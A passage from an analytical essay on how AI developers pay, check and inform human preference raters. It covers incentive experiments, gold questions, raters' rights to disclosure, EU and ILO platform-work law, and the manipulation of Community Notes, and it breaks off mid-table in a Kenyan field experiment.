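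These tests were also small for a method whose mathematics relies on large groups, a limitation that *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, by Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, notes in the earlier literature. Honesty about preferences is also harder to test than honesty about recognition. A researcher can catch false claims of recognition by asking about an invented brand of rum, but can't invent a preference that nobody could sincerely hold.

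### When the numbers make people less honest

Weaver and Prelec's participants never saw the full rule in advance. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested what happens when people see exactly how a rule designed to reward truthful answers pays.

They studied the binarized scoring rule, which economists often use to find out how likely people think something is. It resembles the lottery fix for peer prediction, because a better report gives a person a better chance of winning a fixed prize. In the experiment, a computer picked either a red urn or a blue urn, and students said how likely it was to be red. If a student reported the probability q, her chance of winning $8 was:

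- 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red
- 1 − q² if the urn was blue

Suppose the true chance of red is 80%. The table shows what she can expect from different reports.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

An honest report gives her the best overall chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk, but she has to combine two probabilities to see this. The table also gives her a reason to move her report towards 50%. Reporting 70% lowers her chance of winning by five percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue, which looks like a good trade unless she remembers that red is four times as likely.

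The researchers made lying easy to detect by telling students, before the first guess in each round, the true chance that the urn was red. An honest student only had to repeat that number. The researchers also told everyone that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

What varied was how much more the students learned about the rule. Each version had about 60 participants, who played ten rounds.

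| What students learned besides the advice | False reports overall | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A verbal description without the chances of winning | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Their chance of winning after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Their chance of winning after each round: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| All the chances of winning, plus a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
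| All the chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Showing students the numbers nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Only 15% of those who saw all the numbers told the truth in every round, compared with 50% of those who had only the advice. Danz and colleagues rule out confusion about the task as the main cause because students who saw no numbers could usually repeat the true probability.

When students who saw all the numbers reported falsely, their reports also tended to move towards 50%. One of them wrote that staying at a 75% chance of winning either way seemed the best way to make money, but it was the worst of the four options in the example. Students who saw the numbers were also more likely to say they understood how the experiment calculated their pay (80% compared with 72%), so a developer shouldn't treat a rater saying "I understand" as evidence that an explanation has worked.

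The calculator combined the two probabilities for students and let them confirm that honesty gave them the best chance. It seems to have reduced false reports, especially when the true chance wasn't 50%, but it didn't bring them down to the level of the group without numbers. Some students may have preferred a decent chance of winning in both cases to a better overall chance.

In a separate test, Danz and colleagues removed the guessing task and asked 162 people to choose directly among the pairs of chances the rule offers. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. So the problem comes from which pairs people find attractive, as well as from how the instructions describe the rule.

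#### Does the result hold up?

Danz and colleagues checked whether the numbers also distort opinions that people form themselves. They repeated a well-known study in which men and women add up numbers for money and can choose to compete. Participants then estimated their chances of ranking first, second, third or fourth in a group of four.

When participants saw no numbers about the payment rule, men rated their chances of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well, as in the original study. When participants saw the numbers, men's estimates moved towards the middle, and the gap was about four points and not statistically significant. A researcher who used only the second version would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

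An older payment rule based on squared errors showed the same pattern. When the true chance wasn't 50%, 39.2% of reports were false with numbers and 25.6% without. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the center. The reanalysis rules out some errors of analysis but isn't a test on new people. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review, concludes that the most popular payment rules of this kind discourage truthful answers.

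#### Why feedback helped in one experiment and hurt in another

Both teams showed people the results of their answers after each question or round. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, people facing both incentives became more honest as they saw these results, while Danz and colleagues' students became less honest.

The most likely reason is the size of the penalty. A student who reported 70% instead of 80% lowered their chance of winning $8 by one percentage point, an average loss of about eight cents. Claiming to recognize an invented item cost people much more. Weaver and Prelec estimate that someone who claimed to recognize every item would have earned an average of 8 cents per item, even with the 25-cent reward for each claim. People in that group actually earned 35 cents.

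People in the recognition task also had no safe middle option, because they could answer only yes or no. This suggests that a developer can explain payments more safely when raters choose between two answers and a dishonest choice noticeably lowers their pay. Danz and colleagues likewise suggest asking simpler questions, such as which outcome is most likely, with larger differences in pay.

A six-point scale like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference has safer options near the middle. If a vendor fined raters according to how far they were from a colleague's score, a rater who thought A was much better might say it was only slightly better. Raters could also hedge under Hao and Duan's weighting formula, which uses the probabilities they report and also uses squared errors. A rater who is 80% sure might report 65%, and the developer would think she was less certain than she was.

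### Is it enough to say that honesty pays?

The results support telling raters that honesty pays and leaving out the detailed payoffs. But all of Danz and colleagues' students received this advice, so the experiment shows only the effect of adding the detailed payoffs to it.

The researchers were uneasy about their result because economists design payment rules so that people will respond to them, and it would be strange if the best rule were one that nobody could see. The verbal description is a good compromise. Students were told how the computer would use two random numbers to decide whether they won, but not the chances for each report, which a student who was good at mathematics could work out. With this description, the false-report rate was not significantly different from the rate with advice alone.

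A developer could also offer the details to anyone who asks. Danz and colleagues let the students who saw no numbers request the exact rule at the end of the experiment, and only one of the 60 did. Raters who depend on the work for their income would probably be more curious, but most might still be satisfied with a short explanation if they could easily get the longer one.

#### When the advice is deceptive

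The advice is true under the binarized scoring rule for anyone who wants the best chance of winning, but it would be false under agreement pay. There, the rater who prefers A would expect to earn $30 from 100 such questions if she followed the advice and $70 if she ignored it. The developer would get honest data by misleading her about her pay, and she would lose money because she trusted the advice.

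Peer prediction falls between these cases. Honesty pays best on average if the other raters are honest and share roughly the same expectations. A developer that knows raters are coordinating their answers can't truthfully tell a newcomer that honesty will earn her the most. A developer that drops anyone who has one bad week would have to qualify that claim, because a rater with an unusual opinion might be safer copying the majority.

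Even Weaver and Prelec's first experiment went slightly beyond the theory, because the proof concerns a person's expected score, but the $25 went to the top third of scorers. Someone who wants to finish near the top may do better with a risky strategy than with the one that has the highest average score. But false claims scored so badly in the truth serum groups that honesty was probably still the best strategy.

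A developer can test its advice to raters by asking whether a rater who later worked through the full payment rule would find that following the advice had cost her money. If so, the developer should change the rule or withdraw the advice. For a peer prediction scheme, it might accurately say, "Over many questions, you should earn the most by giving your own answer, as long as most other raters do the same." This includes the most important condition, which "honesty pays" leaves out.

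A developer that can't honestly say even this can still ask raters to be honest, or pay them a flat rate. Flat pay gives raters no incentive to work hard, but it avoids penalizing them for unusual opinions.

### Telling raters about hidden checks

Gold questions avoid the problem of paying raters for agreement because their answers are already known. A developer can tell raters that these checks exist without telling them which questions are checks, and the two disclosures have very different effects.

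Raters who know that some questions are checks ("gold questions"), but not which ones, have to be careful with all of them. If a project has two gold questions with two possible answers each, a rater who guesses on every question has a 25% chance of passing both. If she knows which questions they are, she can easily pass by answering those two carefully and clicking at random on the rest.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden checks with obvious ones. The researchers hired 90 people through the research platform Prolific to judge which of two chatbot replies was safer. Each person answered nine questions, two of them checks, and could earn a bonus of half the base payment for getting both checks right. In the instructions, the researchers told everyone about the checks and said they looked similar to the other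 questions.

For 45 people, the two checks were ordinary questions with very clear answers. The other 45 saw the same questions with an added sentence identifying them as attention checks and specifying which response to choose. The table shows people's accuracy on the remaining seven questions.

| Type of check | People who passed both checks | People who failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
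| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Obvious | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden checks were somewhat better at separating careful raters from careless ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that these checks may also have influenced behavior more strongly, but the difference doesn't establish this, because a better test will produce a larger gap between those who pass and those who fail even if everybody works as hard as before.

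The obvious checks also had a flaw that may have made them look worse. The instruction appeared at the end of the user's prompt and sometimes conflicted with the task. In one question, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media, and the instruction was to select the reply that explained how. A careful rater who chose the safer reply would have failed the check.

#### Do warnings make raters more careful?

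Since all 90 people knew about the checks, the experiment can't show whether telling them made any difference. A developer could find out by warning only half of its raters and comparing the two groups' work on the same questions. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* lists 14 ways to motivate raters, and it separates just telling raters that someone will review their answers from financial penalties for mistakes. A test that combined the two couldn't show which one caused any difference.

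There is a good theoretical reason to disclose the checks, at least if they affect pay. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' economic model, the company first announces how it will pay, and the rater then decides how hard to work. A bonus she doesn't know about can't motivate her. Hidden checks can still help the company remove bad work, but only after paying for it.

A warning could also lead a rater to guess what the reviewer wants, which would be harmless when the question is about drug doses but harmful when it is about her own taste. It would be safer to tell her that the checks cover only questions with clear answers and that nobody will mark her down for an unusual preference. The developer would then have to keep opinion questions out of the checks.

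Choosing good gold questions is harder than it sounds. Liu, Cai and colleagues used the questions on which an existing reward model was most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with the recorded preference in more than 90% of its most confident cases, but it was sometimes confident and wrong. They recommend that human experts check the selection. Without that check, a developer could penalize raters for noticing the old model's mistakes.

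#### Should raters know the pass mark?

A rater who knows the pass mark can work just hard enough to reach it. Suppose she needs 85% on the gold questions for a bonus. If there are only a few questions, luck matters a lot, so she may aim for 95% to be safe. If there are hundreds, she can aim for barely more than 85% and still be fairly sure of the bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove more generally that a rater who faces a fixed pass mark lowers her effort towards the minimum needed to pass as the number of checks grows.

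This isn't necessarily a reason for secrecy. The developer can set the pass mark at the quality it wants, which gives the rater a clear target. The developer can also pay in proportion to her score, so that she always gains something by improving. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds of payment with an ideal in which the developer can see exactly how carefully each rater works. Increasing the number of checks per rater from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall from this ideal to about a quarter of its original size under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a pass mark.

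A small set of gold questions is also harder to keep hidden, because raters who discuss their work can soon recognize the ones that keep coming up. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few dozen to a hundred. A developer that tells raters the checks exist should expect some of them to look for patterns, so it needs to replace the questions regularly.

#### Checks for questions without a right answer

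Gold questions can't show whether a rater is careful with close calls. Asking an expert to judge the same pairs doesn't help much either. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin. If 60% of people prefer answer A and the expert has a 60% chance of choosing it, a careful rater will agree with the expert 52% of the time, and the coin flipper 50%. If both figures are 95%, a careful rater will agree about 90% of the time.

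Most preference questions are closer to the first case. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 of each rater's answers to identify careless raters with reasonable confidence. Doing this every week would take so much expert time that a company might as well have the experts do the rating.

They recommend giving a rater some of the same questions twice and checking whether her answers match. A careful rater should usually agree with herself, even if nobody else does, so this method doesn't punish minority opinions. But it would penalize some raters who have no settled opinion, which Ghafouri and colleagues found to be common. A rater who gives different answers to an unimportant question about tone may be as careful as anyone else.

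Repeated questions are also riskier to disclose than gold questions. A rater who knows about them can be perfectly consistent without reading the answers if she follows any simple rule, such as always choosing the longer one. The model doesn't cover this strategy because its careless raters answer at random. A developer that tells raters about repeated questions should therefore combine them with gold questions on which the longer answer is sometimes clearly worse.

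## What do raters have a right to know?

Developers may owe raters some information even if disclosing it doesn't improve the data. The three main arguments for this are based on consent, fair treatment at work, and legitimacy. They support different disclosures, and only the argument from legitimacy gives raters a strong general claim to know the aggregation rule.

### Consent

The argument from consent has three premises:

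1. People have a strong interest in not helping to build something they think is wrong.
2. A rater can't act on this interest unless she knows what her work is for.
3. The developer usually knows this, and the rater usually can't find out for herself.

It follows that the developer should tell her before she starts.

Raters who aren't told what their work is for can end up contributing to a military project without knowing it. In October 2017, Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, a company that divided data work among people online and later renamed itself Figure Eight. The Intercept (2019) reported that the images were for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to help Air Force analysts sort through drone video and choose targets. Crowdworkers labeled the images so that Google's AI could learn to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure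 Eight, confirmed that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or for the military. He said customers could choose to identify themselves but stayed anonymous most of the time.

Figure Eight's workers usually got some explanation. One said that a task might come with a reason, such as helping machines to recognize a certain product, but not with the name of the company that would receive the data. A Maven worker could have read a true explanation, that she was helping a machine to recognize buildings, without learning the fact she was most likely to object to, that the work was for the military.

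Google's own employees did learn about the project. Several resigned, others demanded that the company give up "warfare technology", and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The crowdworkers had no chance to make the same choice, and we don't know how many would have refused. Pleskow said he knew of no discontent among them after the project became public, but workers who had labeled anonymous images might never have realized that the images were for the Pentagon. The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially if it is morally or politically controversial.

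Developers often don't know what a rater's work will be used for, and this is the most serious objection to the argument. A steelworker doesn't learn where every beam goes, and a rater who makes a chatbot clearer makes it clearer for teachers, scammers and soldiers. This is a good reason not to require developers to list every possible use, but it doesn't excuse hiding a use they already have in mind, as Google did when it sent the images.

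Client confidentiality is a better reason for secrecy, but a vendor can often respect it by describing the use without naming the client. The vendor could have told the Maven workers, "These images will help a military analyze drone video." That would have covered most of what they needed to know without mentioning Google, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to Google itself. If a military project is too secret for even that description, the vendor could recruit only people who have agreed in advance to do unspecified military work.

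The argument also supports telling raters whether their judgments will train a model or only test it. A chemist might agree to check whether a chatbot gives out instructions for making a nerve agent, but refuse to help it give better ones. How the ratings are combined matters much less here, because few people would change their minds about a project after learning that it uses the median.

A rater who needs the money may not have much choice even if she knows how her judgments will be used. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, says in its preamble that platforms can't assume workers freely consent to the processing of their personal data, because workers often can't refuse without harming their position. For the same reason, a rater's signature on a consent form is weak evidence that she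 approves of the project. But this doesn't justify withholding the information, since she may still be able to skip one project and take another.

#### Are raters research subjects?

The Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on people in the United States, generally requires researchers to tell subjects what a study is for when asking for their consent. Kaushik, Lipton and London argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) that whether this applies to crowdworkers depends on the work, because some are human subjects while others are extensions of the research team.

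Roughly, a human subject is a living person whom a researcher interacts with and gathers information about. If a nurse marks which of two chatbot answers gives the right dose, the researcher learns about the answers, and the nurse is more like a research assistant. If the researcher wants to find out how often nurses disagree about doses, the same judgment is information about the nurse.

Raters in the extension role therefore usually resemble research assistants, while raters who report their own views as evidence of public opinion are closer to research subjects. Community Alignment is hard to classify because the same choices can be used to train a chatbot or to study how opinions differ between countries.

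If a rater is a research subject, researchers have to explain the study's purpose, procedures and risks to her, but they seldom have to explain the formula they will use to analyze her answers. Ethics boards can also let researchers withhold information in low-risk studies. Product development that a company funds itself usually falls outside the Common Rule. Research ethics therefore supports telling raters that their judgments will be used for training, but it adds little to the case for disclosing aggregation rules or weights.

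### Fair treatment at work

The argument from fair treatment applies even to a rater who doesn't care what the model learns. The scores she receives can determine whether she gets paid and keeps the work, and it is unfair to penalize people for failing a standard they could not know or challenge. So a company that pays or drops raters according to their scores should tell them what it is scoring and what happens if they do badly.

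Raters also need this information to decide whether a job is worth taking. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man named John who spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened and called the pay scale "wacky". Contractors who trained AI for Uber and Google complained of chaotic scheduling and opaque dismissals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. These are individual complaints, but they fit the survey by the Communications Workers of America, in which most data workers were unsure how they were being judged.

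A vendor could reply that keeping its checks secret also protects honest raters, because cheats take work from them. That is a fair reason to hide some details. But learner drivers know what a driving test covers and how many mistakes they can make, even though they don't know the route. Similarly, a vendor can tell raters what its hidden gold questions cover and how many they can miss, without revealing which questions they are.

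A vendor will find it harder to be both fair and discreet after it accuses a rater of cheating. Suppose it suspends a rater for copying AI-generated text because her typing was suspiciously regular. She can't defend herself if she is told only that she broke the rules, but if the vendor tells her about the typing, cheats will learn to type less regularly. The vendor could at least tell her which task raised the suspicion and let her explain to a person how she wrote her response. This would reveal some of what the vendor knows, but an honest rater needs that much to clear her name.

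Disclosure can't make a bad standard fair, either. Coyne argues that testing raters against the designers' own answers suits the extension role. Checking whether raters agree with one another can also make sense if there is a fact to discover, but not if they are reporting the range of public opinion or deciding on the public's behalf, because then there is no reason to expect them to agree. A vendor that announces it will drop raters who often disagree with the others is honest with them, but it still punishes them for opinions the project asked for.

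A rater has only a limited claim, on grounds of fairness, to know how much weight her judgments get. If the developer halves that weight but pays her the same, she loses influence over the model but no income. If a low weight also keeps her off the next project, the company is using it to judge her, and she should know about it.

### Legitimacy

The argument from legitimacy is about raters who decide something for the public:

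1. The panel's decision binds the developer because of whom the members represent and how they voted, rather than because they found the right answer.
2. The same votes can produce different results under different rules, so the choice of rule is part of the decision.
3. The members and the public can't properly accept or challenge a decision if part of it is secret.

The developer should therefore disclose the aggregation rule and the weights.

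Suppose a representative panel of 100 people decides how a chatbot should handle political questions. Forty members want plain answers, 35 want answers with caveats, and 25 want the chatbot to refuse. If the option with the most first choices wins, the chatbot will answer plainly. But if the top two options go to a runoff, and the 25 who wanted refusals all prefer caveats to plain answers, caveats will win by 60 to 40. A developer that can pick the rule after seeing the votes can get the policy it already wanted and still claim that the public chose it.

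One objection to telling members the rule is that they can also exploit it. If the 25 who want refusals learn that the option with the most first choices will win, they can vote for caveats instead. Dowding and van Hees would accept this kind of strategic voting, but even someone who disagrees with them can think secrecy is worse, because a strategic voter controls one vote in a hundred, while a developer with a secret rule may be able to control the result.

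A developer could give the rule to an outside auditor before the vote and publish it afterwards. This would stop the developer from changing the rule, but members would still have to lend their names to a decision without knowing how it would be made.

The weights also need to be public. Coyne suggests that in the authority role, there may be a case for adjusting votes by group membership when a minority's preferences differ greatly from the majority's. This could be fair, but a member whose vote counts for half as much as her neighbor's should have the chance to object. Coyne also notes that majority rule is often thought to give people a reason to accept results they voted against, particularly if they may win on other issues. A member who can't tell whether the developer followed majority rule doesn't have that reason.

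A deeper doubt is whether raters can have any authority at all, since the developer chooses the panel and writes the questions. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then leave them to make their own decisions. The comparison holds only if the developer also lets the panel decide for itself, and outsiders can't check this unless they know the rule for how the panel's judgments are weighted and used.

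#### When a secret rule is acceptable

The legitimacy argument applies to few raters today. The InstructGPT contractors weren't a public panel, for example, so hiding the details of how OpenAI combined their rankings didn't deprive anyone of a vote.

For projects like that, protecting trade secrets can be a good reason not to disclose the aggregation rule. A developer may have spent a lot of money working out which raters to trust on which subjects. If it explains the method to thousands of contractors, some of whom also work for its rivals, the method is unlikely to stay secret. Not every rule is that valuable, though, and NVIDIA published its own in a research paper.

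A developer that considers its rule for weighting judgments too valuable to publish can still ask people for their opinions, but it shouldn't tell the public that those people made the decision.

### How the answer depends on the role

The table shows how strong a rater's claim to each disclosure is in each role, and which argument it mainly rests on.

| Disclosure | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
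|---|---|---|---|
| Training use | Strong (consent) | Strong (consent) | Strong (consent and legitimacy) |
| Criteria | Strong (fair treatment) | Strong (fair treatment) | Strong (legitimacy) |
| Aggregation rule | Weak | Usually weak | Strong (legitimacy) |
| Own weight | Weak unless it affects her work or pay | Weak unless it affects her work or pay | Strong (legitimacy) |
| Scoring and pay | Strong (fair treatment) | Strong (fair treatment) | Strong for any paid panel (fair treatment) |

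Raters have a claim to know what their work will be used to train, almost regardless of their role. The Maven labelers had no say in what the Pentagon did, but they still had a claim to know that they were helping it.

What the criteria must include depends on the rater's role. In the extension role, a rater needs to know what the designers want. In the evidence role, she needs to know whether the question is about a fact or about what her community thinks. A panel member needs to know what she is deciding. Coyne's example is asking whether the system should be unable to produce an output, which tells the rater what her answer will do, unlike asking only whether the output is offensive.

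Experts in the evidence role sometimes have a stronger claim to know the aggregation rule. Suppose a company hires nurses to check a chatbot's advice on doses and then advertises that nurses approved it. If two of them spotted a dangerous error and the company discarded their scores as outliers, it has used their profession's reputation to support a verdict they rejected. Before agreeing to take part, a nurse could reasonably ask how the company will treat dissent. This is an argument from consent, because the rule affects what she is helping the company to claim.

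### What the law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive comes closest to writing the fair-treatment argument into law. It covers companies that organize paid work online at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The company can be based anywhere, but the work has to take place in the EU. The preamble mentions "tagging" on platforms for small online tasks, so the directive should cover many AI raters there. Its rules on automated systems also protect self-employed workers and people who work through subcontractors.

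Under Article 9, a platform has to tell its workers in plain written language:

- that it uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them
- what kinds of data and behavior it monitors, and why
- the main factors in automated decisions and their relative importance
- the grounds for suspending an account or refusing to pay

Workers must receive the information that directly affects them by their first working day, and again whenever they ask. Under other articles, a human must make any decision to suspend an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

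Suppose a platform assigns tasks using a score that combines accuracy on gold questions, agreement with colleagues, and speed. It would have to tell raters about all three factors and their relative importance, but apparently not which questions are the gold ones. Article 9 contains no exception for trade secrets or gaming, but describing the main factors reveals much less than the whole formula would. If a dispute reaches court, the preamble to the European Union's directive says that judges should be able to order a platform to disclose confidential evidence, with measures to protect it.

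#### Does it cover aggregation rules and weights?

The duty to explain automated decisions covers those that significantly affect the worker, such as decisions about her tasks, pay or account. It probably doesn't extend to how a developer combines ratings, because giving a rater's judgments half weight changes the model but not her working conditions. But if the platform used the reliability estimate behind that weight to decide who gets the next project, the duty could apply, because the estimate would then be a factor in a decision about her.

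The European Union's directive defines monitoring to include evaluating a person's work electronically, whether or not anything happens to the person as a result. A platform that estimates each rater's reliability might therefore have to disclose that it does this and why, even if only the training algorithm uses the estimate. Raters would still not learn from this how the developer combines their votes.

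The directive supports the argument from consent even less. Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers why they are monitored, but not what the work is for or who the client is, so it wouldn't have required Figure Eight to mention the Pentagon. The directive also covers only paid work, so it excludes unpaid members of public panels, who have the strongest claim to know the aggregation rule.

Most raters in Europe can't yet rely on these rights. Governments had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the necessary laws. About half of the other countries were still debating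 theirs. Without a national law, a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company.

#### Data protection and the complaints against Scale AI

Raters in the EU already have a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. A reliability score or training weight stored under a rater's name is probably personal data, so she may be able to get it by asking. She has a weaker legal claim to the aggregation rule, which isn't information about her. The right may not help if the vendor has removed the names and the developer can't tell which ratings are hers.

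The right is useful only if companies respond. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI, which runs the rating platform Outlier and was one of the vendors for HelpSteer3-Preference. On October 27, 2026, the group filed two complaints in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, each on behalf of an individual worker.

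Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) explains that the complaints allege Outlier tracks workers with advertising and analytics tools, makes them go through repeated biometric identity checks, and has left requests for their own data unanswered. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the alleged tracking includes keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that noyb wants regulators to examine how the platform assigns tasks.

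Scale AI told The Register, a technology news site, that the claims are unfounded and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo reported on them. If regulators agree with noyb about the unanswered requests, raters may find it easier to learn what vendors have recorded about them. The complaints don't challenge how Scale AI's customers combine the ratings they buy.

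#### The new global treaty

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. The convention applies to workers regardless of their employment status (Eurofound, 2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the convention addresses.

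The new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy has rules similar to the EU's. Companies must tell workers about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them, according to Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026). Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions, and for a review with human involvement if a company suspends them or refuses to pay them. Privacy International welcomed the treaty but criticized some of its language on automated decisions as vague.

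The convention could eventually help raters in countries that the EU directive doesn't reach, but it binds only governments that ratify it. Even in those countries, its duties concern how platforms manage their workers, so a rater could learn why she lost her account without learning how an AI developer had weighted her judgments.

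## Which disclosures can be made without inviting manipulation?

A developer that decides to explain its rules to raters must still work out which details the raters could exploit. There is little evidence on this from AI developers, but other organizations have faced the same choice between openness and secrecy. One of the most open is Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X.

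### How Community Notes counts ratings

In X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes the rating data and the algorithm that combines the ratings so that anyone can audit them. Raters can therefore find out how their votes count, which the published instructions for InstructGPT and HelpSteer3-Preference didn't cover.

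X doesn't simply show the notes that most raters like. It looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the formula:

predicted rating = average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A computer searches for the values of these numbers that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. Raters who usually agree with each other get similar viewpoint numbers, which usually reflect their politics. X can show a note to the public if its helpfulness is above 0.40.

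Suppose the average rating plus the rater's leniency is 0.2 for everyone, and each rater's viewpoint is either −0.5 or 0.5. (These numbers are made up, and the example ignores the penalty.) Sixteen raters at −0.5 find a note helpful, and four at 0.5 don't. The note has 80% support, but the raters split entirely by viewpoint. If the note's viewpoint is −1, the last term adds 0.5 for one side and subtracts 0.5 for the other, which leaves a helpfulness of 0.3. Suppose a second note has ten raters on each side, and seven of each ten find it helpful. Both sides rate it alike, so viewpoint explains none of its support, and its helpfulness is 0.5. X can show the second note, with 70% support, but not the first, with 80%.

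Community Notes also gives more weight to contributors who are good at identifying which notes people with different views will find helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removes raters whose ratings consistently conflict with the final verdicts. A rating generally affects the rater's record only if she made it before the note received a verdict, so she can't improve her record by agreeing with a result she has already seen. She can still improve it by guessing the verdict, which is the problem Hao and Duan found with paying or weighting raters for agreement.

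### What happened when outsiders could read the code

Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, tested whether a coordinated group could make a note appear to have support from people with opposing views. They ran simulations on real ratings up to January 2025. The group could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings, but this didn't work for any note that scored low enough to count as unhelpful.

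Publishing the code and the ratings made manipulation easier because a group could use them to estimate the numbers in the formula. X waits 48 hours before releasing new ratings, so a manipulator has to predict how the algorithm will treat a recent note. The researchers found that a simple model could predict this fairly well from the note's text alone.

Their estimate covers only the central formula. X also looks for accounts that rate the same notes suspiciously often, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note also attracts more ratings once it is public, and may then stop being shown.

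During this research, X added another safeguard, which calculates a second score from only the ratings that X asked contributors to give and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. A group that agrees to rate a particular note can't decide whom X will ask. If X asked 1% of raters, the group would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample. The safeguard doesn't depend on secrecy, and X has published its code.

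Four of the seven researchers work for X's parent company, so they have an interest in showing that an open system can be made safe. But their reasoning is sound and applies directly to AI raters. A developer that randomly assigns comparisons to its paid raters already has much the same protection. It lacks that protection with users, who choose what to ask a chatbot and when to click.

#### Manipulation that needs no knowledge of the formula

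Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated ratings and found that Community Notes often fails to publish helpful notes even when every rater is honest. In their large simulations, it failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes, and more than 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. In a small test where everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. Most of these errors therefore seem to come from having few ratings per note rather than from gaming.

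The researchers then added raters who deliberately marked down any note they thought was helpful. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, no helpful notes got through. The filter for unreliable raters stopped working because the dishonest ones had shifted the consensus towards their own ratings. In other simulations, 5–20% of raters were enough to suppress notes from one side.

The exact figure of 12% is uncertain because it comes from a single simulated dataset. But the raters who caused this breakdown didn't coordinate or use the formula, so keeping it secret wouldn't have stopped them. Secrecy is more useful against a small group that needs to know exactly which votes to cast.

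Openness also made this research possible. Truong and colleagues tested X's program because Meta and TikTok, which run similar ones, don't give researchers access to their data or algorithms. An AI developer that keeps its rule secret gives up such free inspection and may learn about a weakness only after someone has exploited it.

### What disclosure cost in Kenya

We can't tell how much accuracy Community Notes loses by being open, because X never ran a secret version alongside the public one. A field experiment in Kenya did make this comparison. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, gave 1,557 people in Nairobi an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated lenders that use such data to decide who gets a loan. In some weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as, for example,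 high earners.

The researchers trained a standard rule on weeks when nobody had a reason to change their behavior. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the rule added about 0.6 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.4 cents for each outgoing text.

They also trained a robust rule that relied less on easily changed behavior. To find out which behavior was easy to change, they spent several weeks paying people to change one thing at a time, for instance by offering 3 shillings for each text. Texts were much easier to change than calls. The robust rule therefore cut the deduction for each outgoing text to about 0.1 cents and ignored incoming texts, while keeping most of the reward for calls.

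In the final weeks, the researchers randomly chose which rule to use and whether to disclose it. People who got a hidden rule knew only the target and the reward. The others saw a formula in plain words, such as 5 shillings more for every ten calls, with sliders to work out the payment for any mix of calls and texts (example in the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

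The table shows the typical error across all the targets, in dollars. The average payment was about $3.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
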